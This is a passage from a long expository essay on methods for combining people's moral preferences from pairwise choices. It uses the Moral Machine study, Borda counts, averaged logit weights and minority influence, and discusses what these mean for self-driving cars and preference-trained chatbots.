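Each dilemma had two groups of one to five characters, and visitors chose which group the car should spare, with no option to treat them equally. In a session of 13 dilemmas, one was completely random and the other 12 were split evenly among six features: gender, age, fitness, social status, species (humans or pets) and the number of characters. These 12 also varied at random in whether the car had to swerve, whether one group was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. There were about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly any visitor saw the same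 one twice.

Awad and colleagues summarised the answers with the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which political scientists use to study how voters respond to candidates' traits. For age, the AMCE is the probability that visitors spare the young characters minus the probability that they spare the old ones, averaged over everything else that varied in the dilemmas. It was 0.49. Since the car always spares one group and kills the other, visitors must have spared the young in about 74.5% of these dilemmas and the old in 25.5%.

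Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. They also favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people, though less strongly.

With so many answers, the standard error of the age effect was only 0.0008. That precision applies to visitors to the website, not to the public, because people chose whether to take part. Awad and colleagues think their sample may resemble the internet-connected, tech-savvy people interested in driverless cars, and they warn policymakers not to treat the data as the final word on what societies prefer.

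Nearly 493,000 visitors also answered a survey about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. Awad and colleagues split them in two by each of these characteristics and found that every average preference pointed the same way in both halves. Men and women both favoured sparing women, for example, but women did so more strongly. This does not show that individuals agreed. If 30% of men and 30% of women wanted to spare the old, both groups would still favour the young on average, and splitting people by gender would not reveal the disagreement within each group.

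Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and grouped them by their nine AMCEs. Three clusters emerged:

- a Western one, with North America and much of Europe
- an Eastern one, with countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia
- a Southern one, with Latin America, France and some places with French influence

Preferences for the young and for people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster than elsewhere, and stronger in the Southern one. Respondents in Southern countries also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets, and a stronger one for sparing women and fit people. The preference for pedestrians who cross legally was about equally strong in all three clusters. Awad and colleagues compared the countries on standardised scores, so a low score on age means a weaker preference for the young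 than in other countries, not necessarily a preference for the old.

Some of these differences match facts about the countries. In countries with more economic inequality, for example, visitors made a bigger distinction between high-status and low-status characters. Random clicking wouldn't produce such patterns, so the answers carry information about the people who gave them. But a pooled worldwide estimate hides the differences, and unless researchers reweight the answers, a country with 448,125 respondents has thousands of times as much influence on it as one with 101. The voting system described earlier avoids this by fitting a model to each country, though each model still pools everyone in that country.

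### When the average favours what most people reject

Political scientists often treat an AMCE as a sign of what the majority prefers. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, show that it can indicate the opposite, even if every respondent is perfectly rational.

Suppose respondents choose between sparing a young group and an old group of the same size, and each group is equally likely to be crossing legally or illegally. If only one group is crossing legally, 60% of respondents spare that group; otherwise, they spare the old. The other 40% always spare the young.

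| Respondents | Spare the young when the law doesn't separate the groups | Spare the young overall |
|---|---|---|
| Law first, then the old (60%) | 0% | 25% |
| Always the young (40%) | 100% | 100% |
| Everyone | 40% | 55% |

The majority spares the young only when the young are crossing legally and the old aren't, which happens in a quarter of the dilemmas. The AMCE for youth is 0.55 − 0.45 = +0.10, although 60% of respondents prefer to spare the old. Age decides every answer the minority gives but only half of the majority's answers, so the minority has more influence on the average.

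The AMCE also depends on which dilemmas the researcher includes. If the two groups always crossed in the same way, the AMCE would be 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, even though the respondents and their values were the same.

In *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*, Bansak and co-authors defend the measure as a meaningful way to combine individual preferences. An earlier version, *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Elections*, explains that an AMCE is the effect of changing one attribute on a candidate's expected share of the vote. This holds regardless of how much voters differ or how strongly they feel.

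This is a good answer for elections, because a party choosing a candidate wants to know who will win more votes, and voters have to take or leave a candidate's traits together. The example can be read similarly, as showing that being young raises a group's share of the choices from 45% to 55%. But someone who reports that people favour saving the young is usually making a claim about people's values, and that claim is false for most people in the example.

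### Average win rates

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, under certain conditions, a pooled logit model ranks options by their Borda count. An option's Borda count is the probability that it wins a comparison with another option, averaged over all the other options. The name comes from a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank lower.

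The theorem assumes unlimited answers, with every pair of options equally likely to come up. The model must give each option its own score, with no formula tying the scores to variables. It also needs a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a single best fit.

If we ignore the penalty, the best fit makes each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Raising an option's score raises its predicted wins against every rival, so an option that wins more often must get a higher score.

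The theorem doesn't strictly cover models that compute scores from weighted variables, like the ones in earlier sections, but a similar condition holds for them. The best-fitting weights make the model's predicted total for each variable, such as the number of lives saved, match the total from respondents' actual choices. These totals depend on what people chose, and only indirectly on how much they cared.

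Suppose 70% of people favour option A by 1 unit and 30% favour option B by 3 units. Everyone answers according to the logit formula, with noise of 1.

A's win rate = 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 0.526

A's average advantage = 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2

A wins 52.6% of comparisons, so the pooled model scores it 0.10 higher than B, even though B is better by 0.2 units on average.

The two measures disagree because the logit curve flattens as preferences get stronger. A preference of 1 unit moves someone's choices 23 percentage points away from an even split, and a preference of 3 units moves them 45 points, so the minority's preference has only about twice the effect despite being three times as strong.

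The pooled model's ranking also depends on the amount of noise. If everyone kept the same values but answered with noise of 3, the curve would be nearly straight over this range, A's win rate would drop to 48.8%, and the model would rank B above A.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example where win rates seem to be the wrong measure. A company uses its customers' comparisons of possible replies to train a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. The minority who need a grant may depend on this information to afford college. A model fitted to everyone's comparisons will lead the chatbot to leave out the information, which helps most users slightly and harms a few badly.

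In other cases we might prefer the win rate. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. An average also assumes that a unit means the same for everyone. So the Borda count is a defensible way to define a consensus, but it is wrong to report pooled weights as what people value on average.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the two rankings agree under some conditions. The pooled model ranks options by average utility, apart from some unusual distributions, if the differences between people's utilities for an option and its average utility have the same distribution for every option, and a person's difference on one option is independent of her difference on another. This assumption would be reasonable if people differed only through random errors, but it is much less plausible for moral dilemmas. People probably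 disagree more about age than about numbers, and someone who puts an unusually high value on rescuing one group of children will probably do the same for the next.

### How other options change the ranking

In the example with two options, the pooled model at least sided with the majority. With three options, it can go against both the majority and the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a case like this one, in which people answer without noise:

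- A is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the other 40%.
- B is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the other 10%, who all belong to the 40% with no use for A.
- C is worth 2 to everyone.

| Option | Average utility | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 2.8 | 40% | | 90% | 65% |
| C | 2.0 | 40% | 10% | | 25% |

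A has the highest average utility and beats each of the others by 60% to 40%. But the pooled model puts B first, because B does so well against C. If the researcher had left C out of the study, A would have come first.

This gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, which is a well-known weakness of the Borda count. The 60% who like A best prefer B to C, but if they all claimed the opposite, B's average win rate would fall to 35% and A would come first. Visitors to a website about hypothetical car crashes have little reason to misreport theirs, but they might if they knew manufacturers would program cars with the results.

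The ranking can also change if the researcher keeps the same options but compares some of them more often. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes a population with two equally common types of people and three options. Raising the third option's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited answers.

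To see how common the problem might be, Shirali and colleagues estimated utilities from the answers to 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys, then calculated how a Borda count would rank the possible answers. For 306 questions (20%), they could alter the ranking by changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons, and for 136 they could change which answer came first. For half of the questions whose ranking could change, shifting less than 23% of the sample from some answers to others was enough. These results were calculated from a model rather than observed in repeated surveys, but they suggest that the problem also occurs outside contrived examples.

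A researcher can avoid part of this by comparing every pair equally often. But she still has to choose which options to include, and adding several that resemble C would help B as much as showing C more often.

### What anonymous comparisons can't reveal

It would be natural to look for a better method that recovers average utility from the same answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always do this. Suppose again that people answer without noise, and consider two populations:

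- Half of the people favour B by 3 units and half favour A by 1.
- Half of the people favour B by 1 unit and half favour A by 3.

Both populations split 50:50, but on average B is better by 1 unit in the first and A is better by 1 unit in the second. Logit noise doesn't remove this ambiguity. In the earlier example, A won 52.6% of comparisons although B was better on average. A would win just as often if everybody favoured it by 0.10 units, in which case A would be better on average.

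Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this ignorance can cost. In their model, each option is worth between 0 and 1 to each person. They define a method's distortion as the best average utility available divided by the average utility of what the method picks. If each person answers only one question, then for any method there are populations where the distortion is at least

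(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

where β measures how sharply answers respond to utility, so that a high β means little noise. If β is 5, someone who values one option at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. The formula then gives about 2.5, so even the best method may achieve only 40% of the possible average utility. If β is 1, the same person picks the better option 73% of the time, and the formula gives only 1.08. Noisy answers are more useful here because their frequencies say something about how strongly people feel.

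This is a worst case, and the results are partly reassuring. The Borda count's distortion can be worse than the best method's, reaching at least roughly β when β is large, but Gölz and colleagues prove that it never exceeds some fixed multiple of β², however many options there are. If people answered with no noise, the worst-case distortion of any voting rule would grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of options.

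An extra assumption can fill some of the gap. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted a model that gives each option an average score and a spread around it. They tested it on comparisons of chatbot replies, half of which raters had judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. Differences between the replies accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in scores when the model was fitted to each half separately, but only 53% when it was fitted to both together. The model had therefore detected the mix of two standards, although the data didn't label which standard each comparison used.

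To do this, the model assumes that each option's score varies in a bell curve, independently of the other options' scores. It would still put A first in the 70:30 example, because a bell curve is symmetrical and can't represent a minority with much stronger feelings than the majority.

Comparisons of two options also don't show which preferences go together. Suppose one boat carries girls, one carries boys and one carries pensioners, and people split 50:50 over which boat to rescue from each pair. Their feelings about the three boats may be unrelated, or the population may be divided over age, so that nearly everyone who would rescue the girls before the pensioners would also rescue the boys before them.

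Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues prove in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) that this problem is general. They assume that utilities vary across people in a bell curve and may be correlated. With three or more options, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations predict the same result for every pair. They also prove that asking people to choose the best of three options does identify the correlations, once the researcher has fixed the zero and scale of utility. In the example, a third of people would choose the pensioners first if feelings about the boats were unrelated, and about half would if people were divided over age. Asking each person about all three pairs would give the same information if their preferences stayed the same and the researcher kept each person's answers together.

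### Several answers from each person

If the logit model is right and the noise is known, a researcher can estimate how strongly a person prefers one option to another by asking them the same question many times. Averaging these estimates across everyone would recover average utility. But repeated questions don't help a method that ignores who gave which answer. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound still applies to the Borda count when each person answers several questions.

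In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) work out how many repeats are enough to rank AI systems by the average utility of their answers. The mathematics is the same for any options. Let Δ be the smallest gap in average utility between any two options. The obvious method estimates each person's preference from her answers, limits the estimate to the range of possible values, and averages over people. The number of repeats it needs from each person grows at least in proportion to 1/Δ², so halving the gap quadruples the minimum.

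The obvious method does badly because its errors don't cancel out. Suppose someone's true preference is 1, the largest value allowed. If her answers happen to give an estimate of 1.3, the method cuts it to 1, but it leaves an estimate of 0.7 unchanged, so her estimates will be too low on average. Adding more people like her makes the average more precise but doesn't reduce this bias.

Aiyer and Shao propose better methods that need a number of repeats proportional only to log(1/Δ), and prove that no method can improve on this rate. Halving the gap then adds a fixed number of repeats. One of these methods lets H(k) stand for 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k, with H(0) = 0. If someone picks A on w occasions out of d, the method estimates her preference for A, in units of noise, as

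H(w) − H(d − w)

If she picks A three times out of four, the estimate is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) − 1 = 0.83. If she picks it all four times, the estimate is 2.08, whereas an ordinary logit fit would give infinity.

Applying this method to the 70:30 example, with a very large number of people, gives these averages:

| Answers per person | Estimated average advantage of A |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.05 |
| 4 | +0.07 |
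| 7 | +0.01 |
| 8 | −0.01 |
| 10 | −0.04 |
| Unlimited | −0.20 |

The method starts to favour B, correctly, once each person has answered the same question eight times, but Moral Machine visitors almost never saw the same dilemma twice.

This reasoning relies heavily on two assumptions, that people answer each repeat afresh rather than sticking to what they said before, and that everyone's answers have the same, known amount of noise. Because the scale of a logit model is arbitrary, the same choices could instead come from the 30% favouring B by only 1 unit and answering with a third of the noise. A's average advantage would then be 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. So even with unlimited repeats, a researcher can't tell whether A or B is better on average without knowing how noisy each person's answers are.

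Collecting just two answers from each person costs much less, and Shirali and colleagues show that these can reveal something about how much people differ. They prove that no method in a broad class, which includes most practical ones, can reliably estimate the variance of people's preferences from anonymous answers. If each person's two answers are linked, a researcher can estimate how much the probability of choosing A varies between people, in the same way that repeated questions gave the size of persistent disagreement. The variance of these probabilities is 0.098 in the 70:30 example.

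Shirali and colleagues convert this into a variance of preferences by dividing it by the square of the logit curve's slope. The conversion treats the curve as a straight line, which is accurate when people differ only a little. In the example, even with the correct average, it gives a variance of about 1.6, while the true variance is 3.36.

Shirali and colleagues use the variance to correct the pooled fit. In a simulated population with three types of people, the correction moved the results closer to average utility. In the 70:30 example it would make the estimate worse, increasing A's lead from 0.10 to 0.17. The variance shows that people differ, but not that the minority has the stronger preference.

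An exact method exists if the researcher can put every question to someone of each type. Imagine a panel of ten people that matches the example, with seven who favour A by 1 unit and three who favour B by 3. For each member, the odds of choosing A are e raised to the power of her preference for A. Multiplying the odds together gives the odds that a unanimous panel has chosen A:

e^(7 × 1 − 3 × 3) = e^−2 = 0.135

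When the panel is unanimous, it therefore chooses B about seven times as often as A, which correctly reflects B's higher average utility. But the panel is unanimous in only about one in 10,000 rounds. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of person, a method that fits a single policy directly to such answers can reliably find the policy with the best average only if it discards every case of disagreement. They suggest fitting a separate model to each type and averaging the results, which uses all of the answers but requires every model's scores to be on the same scale.

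## Averaging the weights of individuals

A researcher can fit a separate model to each person's choices and then average the weights, instead of fitting one model to everyone's choices. The averaged weights give each option the average of its individual scores. In the population where 70% of people favour option A by 1 unit and 30% favour option B by 3, the pooled model put A first, but the average score puts B ahead by 0.2 units. Averaging therefore takes account of how strongly people feel, as long as everyone's weights are on the same scale.

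### The voting-based system

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used this method to design a procedure for self-driving cars. They intend it only for accidents that the car has no technical means of avoiding and that the law doesn't settle. It has four steps:

1. People compare pairs of outcomes.
2. The researchers fit a set of weights to each person's answers.
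3. They average these into a single set.
4. When a dilemma arises, the car uses the averaged weights to simulate how an electorate would rank the available outcomes, and a voting rule picks the winner.

For the first step, Noothigattu and colleagues took 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine, or about 14 per person. For the second, they used a model similar to the logit model, but with a curve based on the normal distribution. The third step happens in advance, because a car with failed brakes has no time to run a million models.

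In the fourth step, the car only has to compute the averaged scores, because Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the outcome with the highest score would be a winner under most familiar voting rules. This holds because the simulated voters all share one set of weights and differ only by random noise. But averaging has already removed the disagreements between real people. In the 70:30 example, real people choose A 52.6% of the time, but an electorate simulated from the average would choose B, by about 55% to 45% under the logit formula.

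### Fourteen answers for 23 weights

The model describes each outcome by 23 variables: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of 20 types of character, and how many there are in total. The total is the sum of the 20 counts. Adding 1 to the weight on the total and subtracting 1 from the weight on each count therefore leaves every score unchanged, so even unlimited answers could not determine these weights individually. This doesn't affect the car's decisions, but it means that the weight on the total can't be interpreted as the value of a life.

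The shortage of answers is a bigger problem. Even if each of a visitor's 14 answers measured some combination of her weights exactly, at least nine other combinations would remain unknown. Each answer actually gives much less information, because it only shows which of two scores is higher. With so few answers, some set of weights will usually reproduce all of them. There is then no best finite estimate, as with respondents who never deviate from a strict priority.

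A penalty on large weights would determine the weights that the answers leave open, but Noothigattu and colleagues describe an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit without one. The result then depends on where the software starts and when it stops. Suppose a visitor's dilemmas include cats but no dogs, and she always saves people over cats. If the software starts every weight at zero, her separate weight on dogs stays at zero, and a dog's score comes entirely from the weight on the total number of characters. The model may then give a dog a much higher score than a cat, although she never expressed a view about dogs.

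Averaging won't remove this error, because the error pulls every such visitor's weight towards the same starting value. The average weight on a type of character would partly depend on how often the website showed that type.

### What the accuracy tests check

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the second step on simulated voters whose true weights they knew. They fitted weights to each voter's comparisons and checked how often the fitted and true weights gave the same winner among five options. With 10 weights per voter, the winners matched 84.3% of the time when each voter made 30 comparisons and 92.4% when each made 100. With 20 weights, they matched 74.6% and 88.2% of the time. The real visitors had more than 20 weights and made fewer than 15 comparisons each.

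The true weights of real visitors are unknown, so the test on the Moral Machine data covers only the averaging. Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model's choice in 3,000 test dilemmas with the winner of a simulated election. To simulate the election, they drew visitors at random, generated a ranking from each visitor's own fitted weights and applied the Borda count. The model's choice matched the election winner 98.2% of the time with two outcomes to choose from and 95.1% with ten.

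This is good evidence that reversals like the one in the 70:30 example were rare among the fitted models, but it isn't evidence that the models described the visitors accurately. Both sides of the comparison used the same fitted weights, so they could agree just as often if those weights misrepresented nearly everyone.

Noothigattu and colleagues concede that 14 answers per person may be too few. They suggest either using the group's answers to fill the gaps in each person's, as Kim and colleagues did, or asking fewer people more questions. Some of the same researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, on how to distribute donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, many of whom answered up to 100 comparisons. The models fitted to their answers predicted comparisons with roughly 90% accuracy.

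Noothigattu and colleagues also expect much of the noise from hasty or ill-informed answers to cancel out in the last two steps. Errors cancel in an average if they are equally likely in either direction. But noise also makes a person's fitted weights smaller, which reduces that person's influence on the average.

### Consistent people count for more

The first section described Ana and Ben, whose weights had the same ratio but different sizes, so an average counted Ben double. This effect is more serious when people disagree. Suppose Ana and Carl both give a life a weight of 0.8, but Ana gives youth 0.4 and Carl gives it −0.4. If both answer with noise of 1, their average weight on youth is 0.

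Suppose Carl has the same values but answers with a quarter of the noise. Since the model fixes everyone's noise at 1, his fitted weights become 3.2 and −1.6. The average is then 2.0 for a life and −0.6 for youth, so the consensus favours the old by 0.3 of a life, although neither person's values have changed. If Carl answered with no noise, his weights would grow until the software stopped, and he could outweigh a great many people like Ana in the average.

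Carl may be consistent because he cares more, in which case some extra influence might be appropriate. He may also be consistent because he read the questions more carefully or applies a simple rule. Someone who finds both sides of a dilemma persuasive will tend to answer less consistently, so averaging gives her less influence.

The obvious remedy is to put everyone's weights on a common scale before averaging, but there are several ways to do this. The table compares three of them for Ana and a third person, Dora, who thinks a group's being old should count as much as three extra lives. It gives each person's weights for a life and for youth, followed by the value of youth in the resulting average.

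| Rule | Ana | Dora | Youth in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A life counts 1 | 1, 0.5 | 1, −3 | −1.25 lives |
| The squared weights add up to 1 | 0.89, 0.45 | 0.32, −0.95 | −0.41 lives |
| Youth counts 1, for or against | 2, 1 | 0.33, −1 | 0 lives |

The first rule would send a lifeboat to an old group even if a young group had one more person. The other two would send it to the larger group. The first rule gives Dora a lot of influence over the treatment of age because she cares relatively little about numbers. The second treats their concerns more evenly, but its result depends on the units of measurement. If the researcher counted lives in tens, the weight on lives would be ten times as large before squaring.

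A researcher can't find out which rule is right by collecting more choices, because all three rules describe the same choices. Giving everyone equal influence is a reasonable moral principle, but the researcher still has to decide what equal influence means.

### Why a 90% preference is not a ninefold value

A similar mistake about scale can occur when weights from choices are used to add up benefits. Kidney exchanges match patients who have willing but incompatible donors. Freedman and co-authors, whose study Noothigattu and colleagues discuss, asked 289 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare eight simplified types of patient. They turned the answers into a weight for each type, so that the probability of preferring one type to another was proportional to its weight:

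P(A over B) = weight of A / (weight of A + weight of B)

When several ways of matching donors and patients tied for the most patients served, the exchange would choose the one with the highest total weight. Since the weights would be used only to break ties, they could not reduce the number of transplants.

If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, the formula gives the patients weights of 9 and 1. Noothigattu and colleagues object that this doesn't make a transplant for the young patient nine times as valuable to society. The 90% measures how often people choose the young patient, which could be because nine people in ten slightly favour the young patient and the tenth disagrees.

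The formula is the logit model in another form, with each weight equal to e raised to the power of a score. The young patient's score is therefore 2.20 higher than the old one's. Adding scores can give a different result from adding weights. Suppose a third type of patient, in middle age, has a weight of 4, and that the exchange must choose between two plans:

| Plan | Total weight | Total score |
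|---|---|---|
| One young patient and one old | 9 + 1 = 10 | 2.20 + 0 = 2.20 |
| Two middle-aged patients | 4 + 4 = 8 | 1.39 + 1.39 = 2.77 |

The two columns fit the comparisons between single patients equally well but favour different plans. The totals in the first column also depend on how carefully people answered. If their answers were twice as noisy, people would choose the young patient over the old one 75% of the time, and the three weights would be 3, 2 and 1. Both plans would then total 4.

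A researcher would have to ask about pairs of patients to find out what people think of the plans, because comparisons between single patients don't show how the benefits to two patients add up.

### How much influence a minority has

Even if everyone's weights are on an agreed scale, averaging may give a minority less than its share of the decisions. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, study a population of two groups. Everyone within a group has the same weights, and each person's squared weights add up to 1. Feffer and colleagues chose this arrangement to isolate the effect of averaging and don't claim that real groups are so uniform.

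We can picture each group's weights as an arrow of length 1, with one axis for each variable. If the options vary equally in all directions, the angle between the arrows determines how often the groups disagree. At 0 degrees they always agree, at 90 degrees they agree about half of all comparisons, and at 180 degrees they never agree. The averaged weights form a third arrow between the two, and the share of disputes that the minority wins is

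(angle between majority and average) / (angle between majority and minority)

Suppose the majority is 70% of the population and cares only about the first variable, while the other 30% cares only about the second. Their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 90 degrees apart, and the average is (0.7, 0.3). That arrow is 23.2 degrees from the majority's, so the minority wins 23.2/90, or about 26%, of disputes. The same calculation for other angles gives:

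| Angle between the groups | Comparisons they agree on | Disputes the 30% minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 83% | 30% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 17% | 12.5% |
| 180° | 0% | 0% |

The minority gets close to its proportional share only when the groups nearly agree. As the groups move further apart, there are more disputes and the minority wins a smaller fraction of them.

Whether this is unfair depends partly on whether disputes are weighted by what is at stake. In the 90-degree case, the minority wins a dispute when the difference on its variable is more than 7/3 times the difference on the majority's. It therefore wins the disputes in which it has the most at stake compared with the majority. Feffer and colleagues' measure leaves this out because it counts every dispute equally. A majority vote on each case would be harsher on the minority, which would lose every dispute.

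The result also depends heavily on the scale of the weights. If nobody normalised them and the minority answered with half the majority's noise, its arrow would be twice as long. The average would then point along (0.7, 0.6), and the minority would win 45% of disputes. With twice the majority's noise, it would win 13%.

### Reporting false weights

Feffer and colleagues then ask what happens if people report whatever weights will serve them best. They find that the majority can always cancel the minority's influence. In the 90-degree example, the majority doesn't care about the second variable but can pretend to oppose it by reporting weights of about 0.90 and −0.43. The average on the second variable is then

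0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1 = 0

so only the first variable counts, exactly as the majority wants. The minority can't improve on this by changing its own report. Neither group can do better given what the other is doing, which game theorists call an equilibrium. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever this game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, the majority wins every dispute.

Some populations have no such equilibrium. With a 30% minority, this happens once the angle between the groups reaches about 155 degrees. The outcome is then unstable, because each group always has a reason to change its report in response to the other's. Feffer and colleagues also argue informally that members of a group needn't conspire if each knows the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average.

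In the model, people report their weights directly, but someone who only answers comparisons could get the same effect by answering as if they held the false weights. This takes knowledge that visitors to the Moral Machine didn't have, though donors and recipients in a food-distribution scheme would be better placed to acquire it.

Feffer and colleagues consider several other ways to combine weights. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each weight separately. No individual can gain by lying about her weights, although a group acting together might. But if more than half the population has identical weights, those weights are the median, so the minority loses every disagreement with the majority even when everyone is honest. They also consider the geometric median, the set of weights with the smallest total distance to everyone's, but people can sometimes manipulate it.

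A third method, randomised dictatorship, picks one person at random and uses her weights. Nobody has a reason to lie, and a 30% minority gets its way in 30% of disputes on average. But if a manufacturer drew one person for all its cars, the minority would have a 70% chance of losing every dispute. Drawing a new person for each accident would avoid that, but nobody could predict what a car would do. Feffer and colleagues also cite earlier writers' objection that major social decisions shouldn't rest on one person's preferences. They suggest adding discussion between the groups, and doubt that any formula alone can reconcile people whose values really conflict.

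### Medians, means and midpoints

The median and the mean both belong to a family of rules that Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, propose for finding a consensus between value systems. For each weight, their method looks for the number c that minimises

|x₁ − c|ᵖ + |x₂ − c|ᵖ + … + |xₙ − c|ᵖ

where x₁ to xₙ are the individuals' weights. The researcher chooses p, which determines how heavily large disagreements count. (The method can also multiply each term by the person's social influence.) Minimising this sum is a form of lp-regression, named after the exponent.

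Suppose three people give a consideration weights of 0, 0 and 0.9. The table compares three candidates for the consensus.

| Consensus | Total distance | Total squared distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 0.45 | 1.35 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

With p = 1 the rule minimises the total distance and gives 0, the median. With p = 2 it minimises the total squared distance and gives 0.3, the mean. As p grows towards infinity, only the largest distance matters, and the result approaches 0.45, halfway between the extremes. The limit would still be 0.45 if a million people had a weight of 0 and one had 0.9.

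Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian and p = ∞ egalitarian, following earlier work on voting. The utilitarian label fits if a person's loss is the distance between her weight and the consensus, but it can mislead. Utilitarians would be more likely to assume that her loss depends on the score she would give to the outcome, and in that case the mean is the rule that picks the outcome with the highest total score.

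To illustrate the method, they applied it to 34 countries in the European Values Study, a large survey. Each country was scored from 0 to 1 on how far it preferred religiosity to permissiveness, with a score above 0.5 meaning that it preferred religiosity. The results below come from a later version of the analysis by Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*.

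| Influence of each country | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.504 | 0.535 | 0.548 | 0.580 |
| By population | 0.444 | 0.495 | 0.521 | 0.580 |

Religiosity comes first for every p if countries count equally, but if they count by population, permissiveness comes first when p is 1 or 2 and religiosity when p is 3 or more. The consensus on whether homosexual couples make good parents also changes, from slight approval at p = 1 to disapproval at p = ∞. The 0.580 is the midpoint between Georgia (0.94) and the Czech Republic (0.22), and the other 32 countries have no effect on it.

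None of these figures is a reliable estimate of European values, and both papers present the exercise as an illustration. A country's preference for religiosity is just the share of its citizens who said religion was important in their lives. Someone can be both religious and permissive, and the survey answers don't show how such a person would choose when the two conflict.

The 2024 paper adds a case with data on individuals. In 2020, residents of a Dutch municipality divided 100 points among six energy policies and explained their choices. From the answers of 795 people, the researchers estimated whether each person considered each of five values, such as leadership or protecting the landscape, relevant (1) or irrelevant (0) to each policy. The most common link between a value and a policy, which was between leadership and letting the municipality take charge, held for 45.2% of people.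 Since no link had a majority, the consensus at p = 1 was that none of the values was relevant to any policy. At p = ∞ every link came out at 0.5, because each held for at least one person and failed to hold for at least one other. Only the mean showed which links were more common.

Lera-Leri and colleagues advise decision-makers to plot how the consensus moves as p increases and to find the value of p at which it is equally far from the two extremes. This usefully shows how much depends on p, but it doesn't give a reason to prefer one value to another.

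### Keeping people's values separate

As an alternative to a single set of weights, Noothigattu and colleagues suggest summarising their visitors' preferences with a small number of models, which would preserve the differences between large camps. They leave open how a car should then decide, since their theorem about voting rules assumes a single model.

In *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) developed a way to learn a separate value system for each agent from its behaviour and comparisons. The researcher names the relevant values, and the method estimates how well each action accords with each value and how much weight each agent gives to the values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested it in two simulations, one about firefighters and one about drivers choosing routes through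 a road network inspired by Shanghai's. In the driver simulation, correlations between the values made the agents' weights harder to learn, as they did for harm and illegality. Keeping the agents separate avoids the distortions of averaging, but each agent's weights still have the problems described in earlier sections.

Another approach is to identify the policies a population would accept and choose among them later. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* used 137 countries as voters and 100 sets of weights as candidate policies. It gives three reasons for ruling out a policy: too few voters approve of it, it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better policy is available. Depending on the voters, these criteria may rule out every policy or none.

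One of the paper's rules for protecting minorities gives each group a veto in proportion to its size. A group with 30% of the voters can block a policy if all its members disapprove of it and rank it below more than 70% of the other candidates. With 100 candidates, the group could block a policy its members all disapprove of if they agreed that 75 others were better.

This rule needs only each voter's ranking and a record of which policies she approves of. Multiplying all of a voter's weights by ten doesn't change her ranking, so consistent voters get no extra influence. But because the zero of a fitted score is arbitrary, a voter's choices between two policies don't show whether she finds either of them acceptable, so someone has to ask her which policies she approves of or assume a cut-off.

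The veto also depends on which policies are on the list. Suppose somebody adds 20 policies that the 30% group likes even less than the one it blocked. The group now prefers 75 of the 120 policies to the blocked one, or 62.5%, which is no longer enough for a veto. The blocked policy becomes acceptable although no voter has changed her mind about it.

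## Whether a fitted consensus has moral authority

Suppose a researcher knows everyone's weights exactly, and nobody disputes how she combined them. The people running a lifeboat station could still ask why they should follow the combined weights.

### When people dispute the principles

Noothigattu and colleagues proposed their voting system for self-driving cars because philosophers have debated ethical principles for centuries without settling them. Step by step, their argument is:

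1. A car that can't avoid an accident has to do something.
2. No agreed principle determines what it should do.
3. Where people dispute the principles, society's view should decide.
4. The averaged weights represent society's view.

They would let ethical and legal principles take over wherever someone can specify them, and fall back on the weights in the remaining cases.

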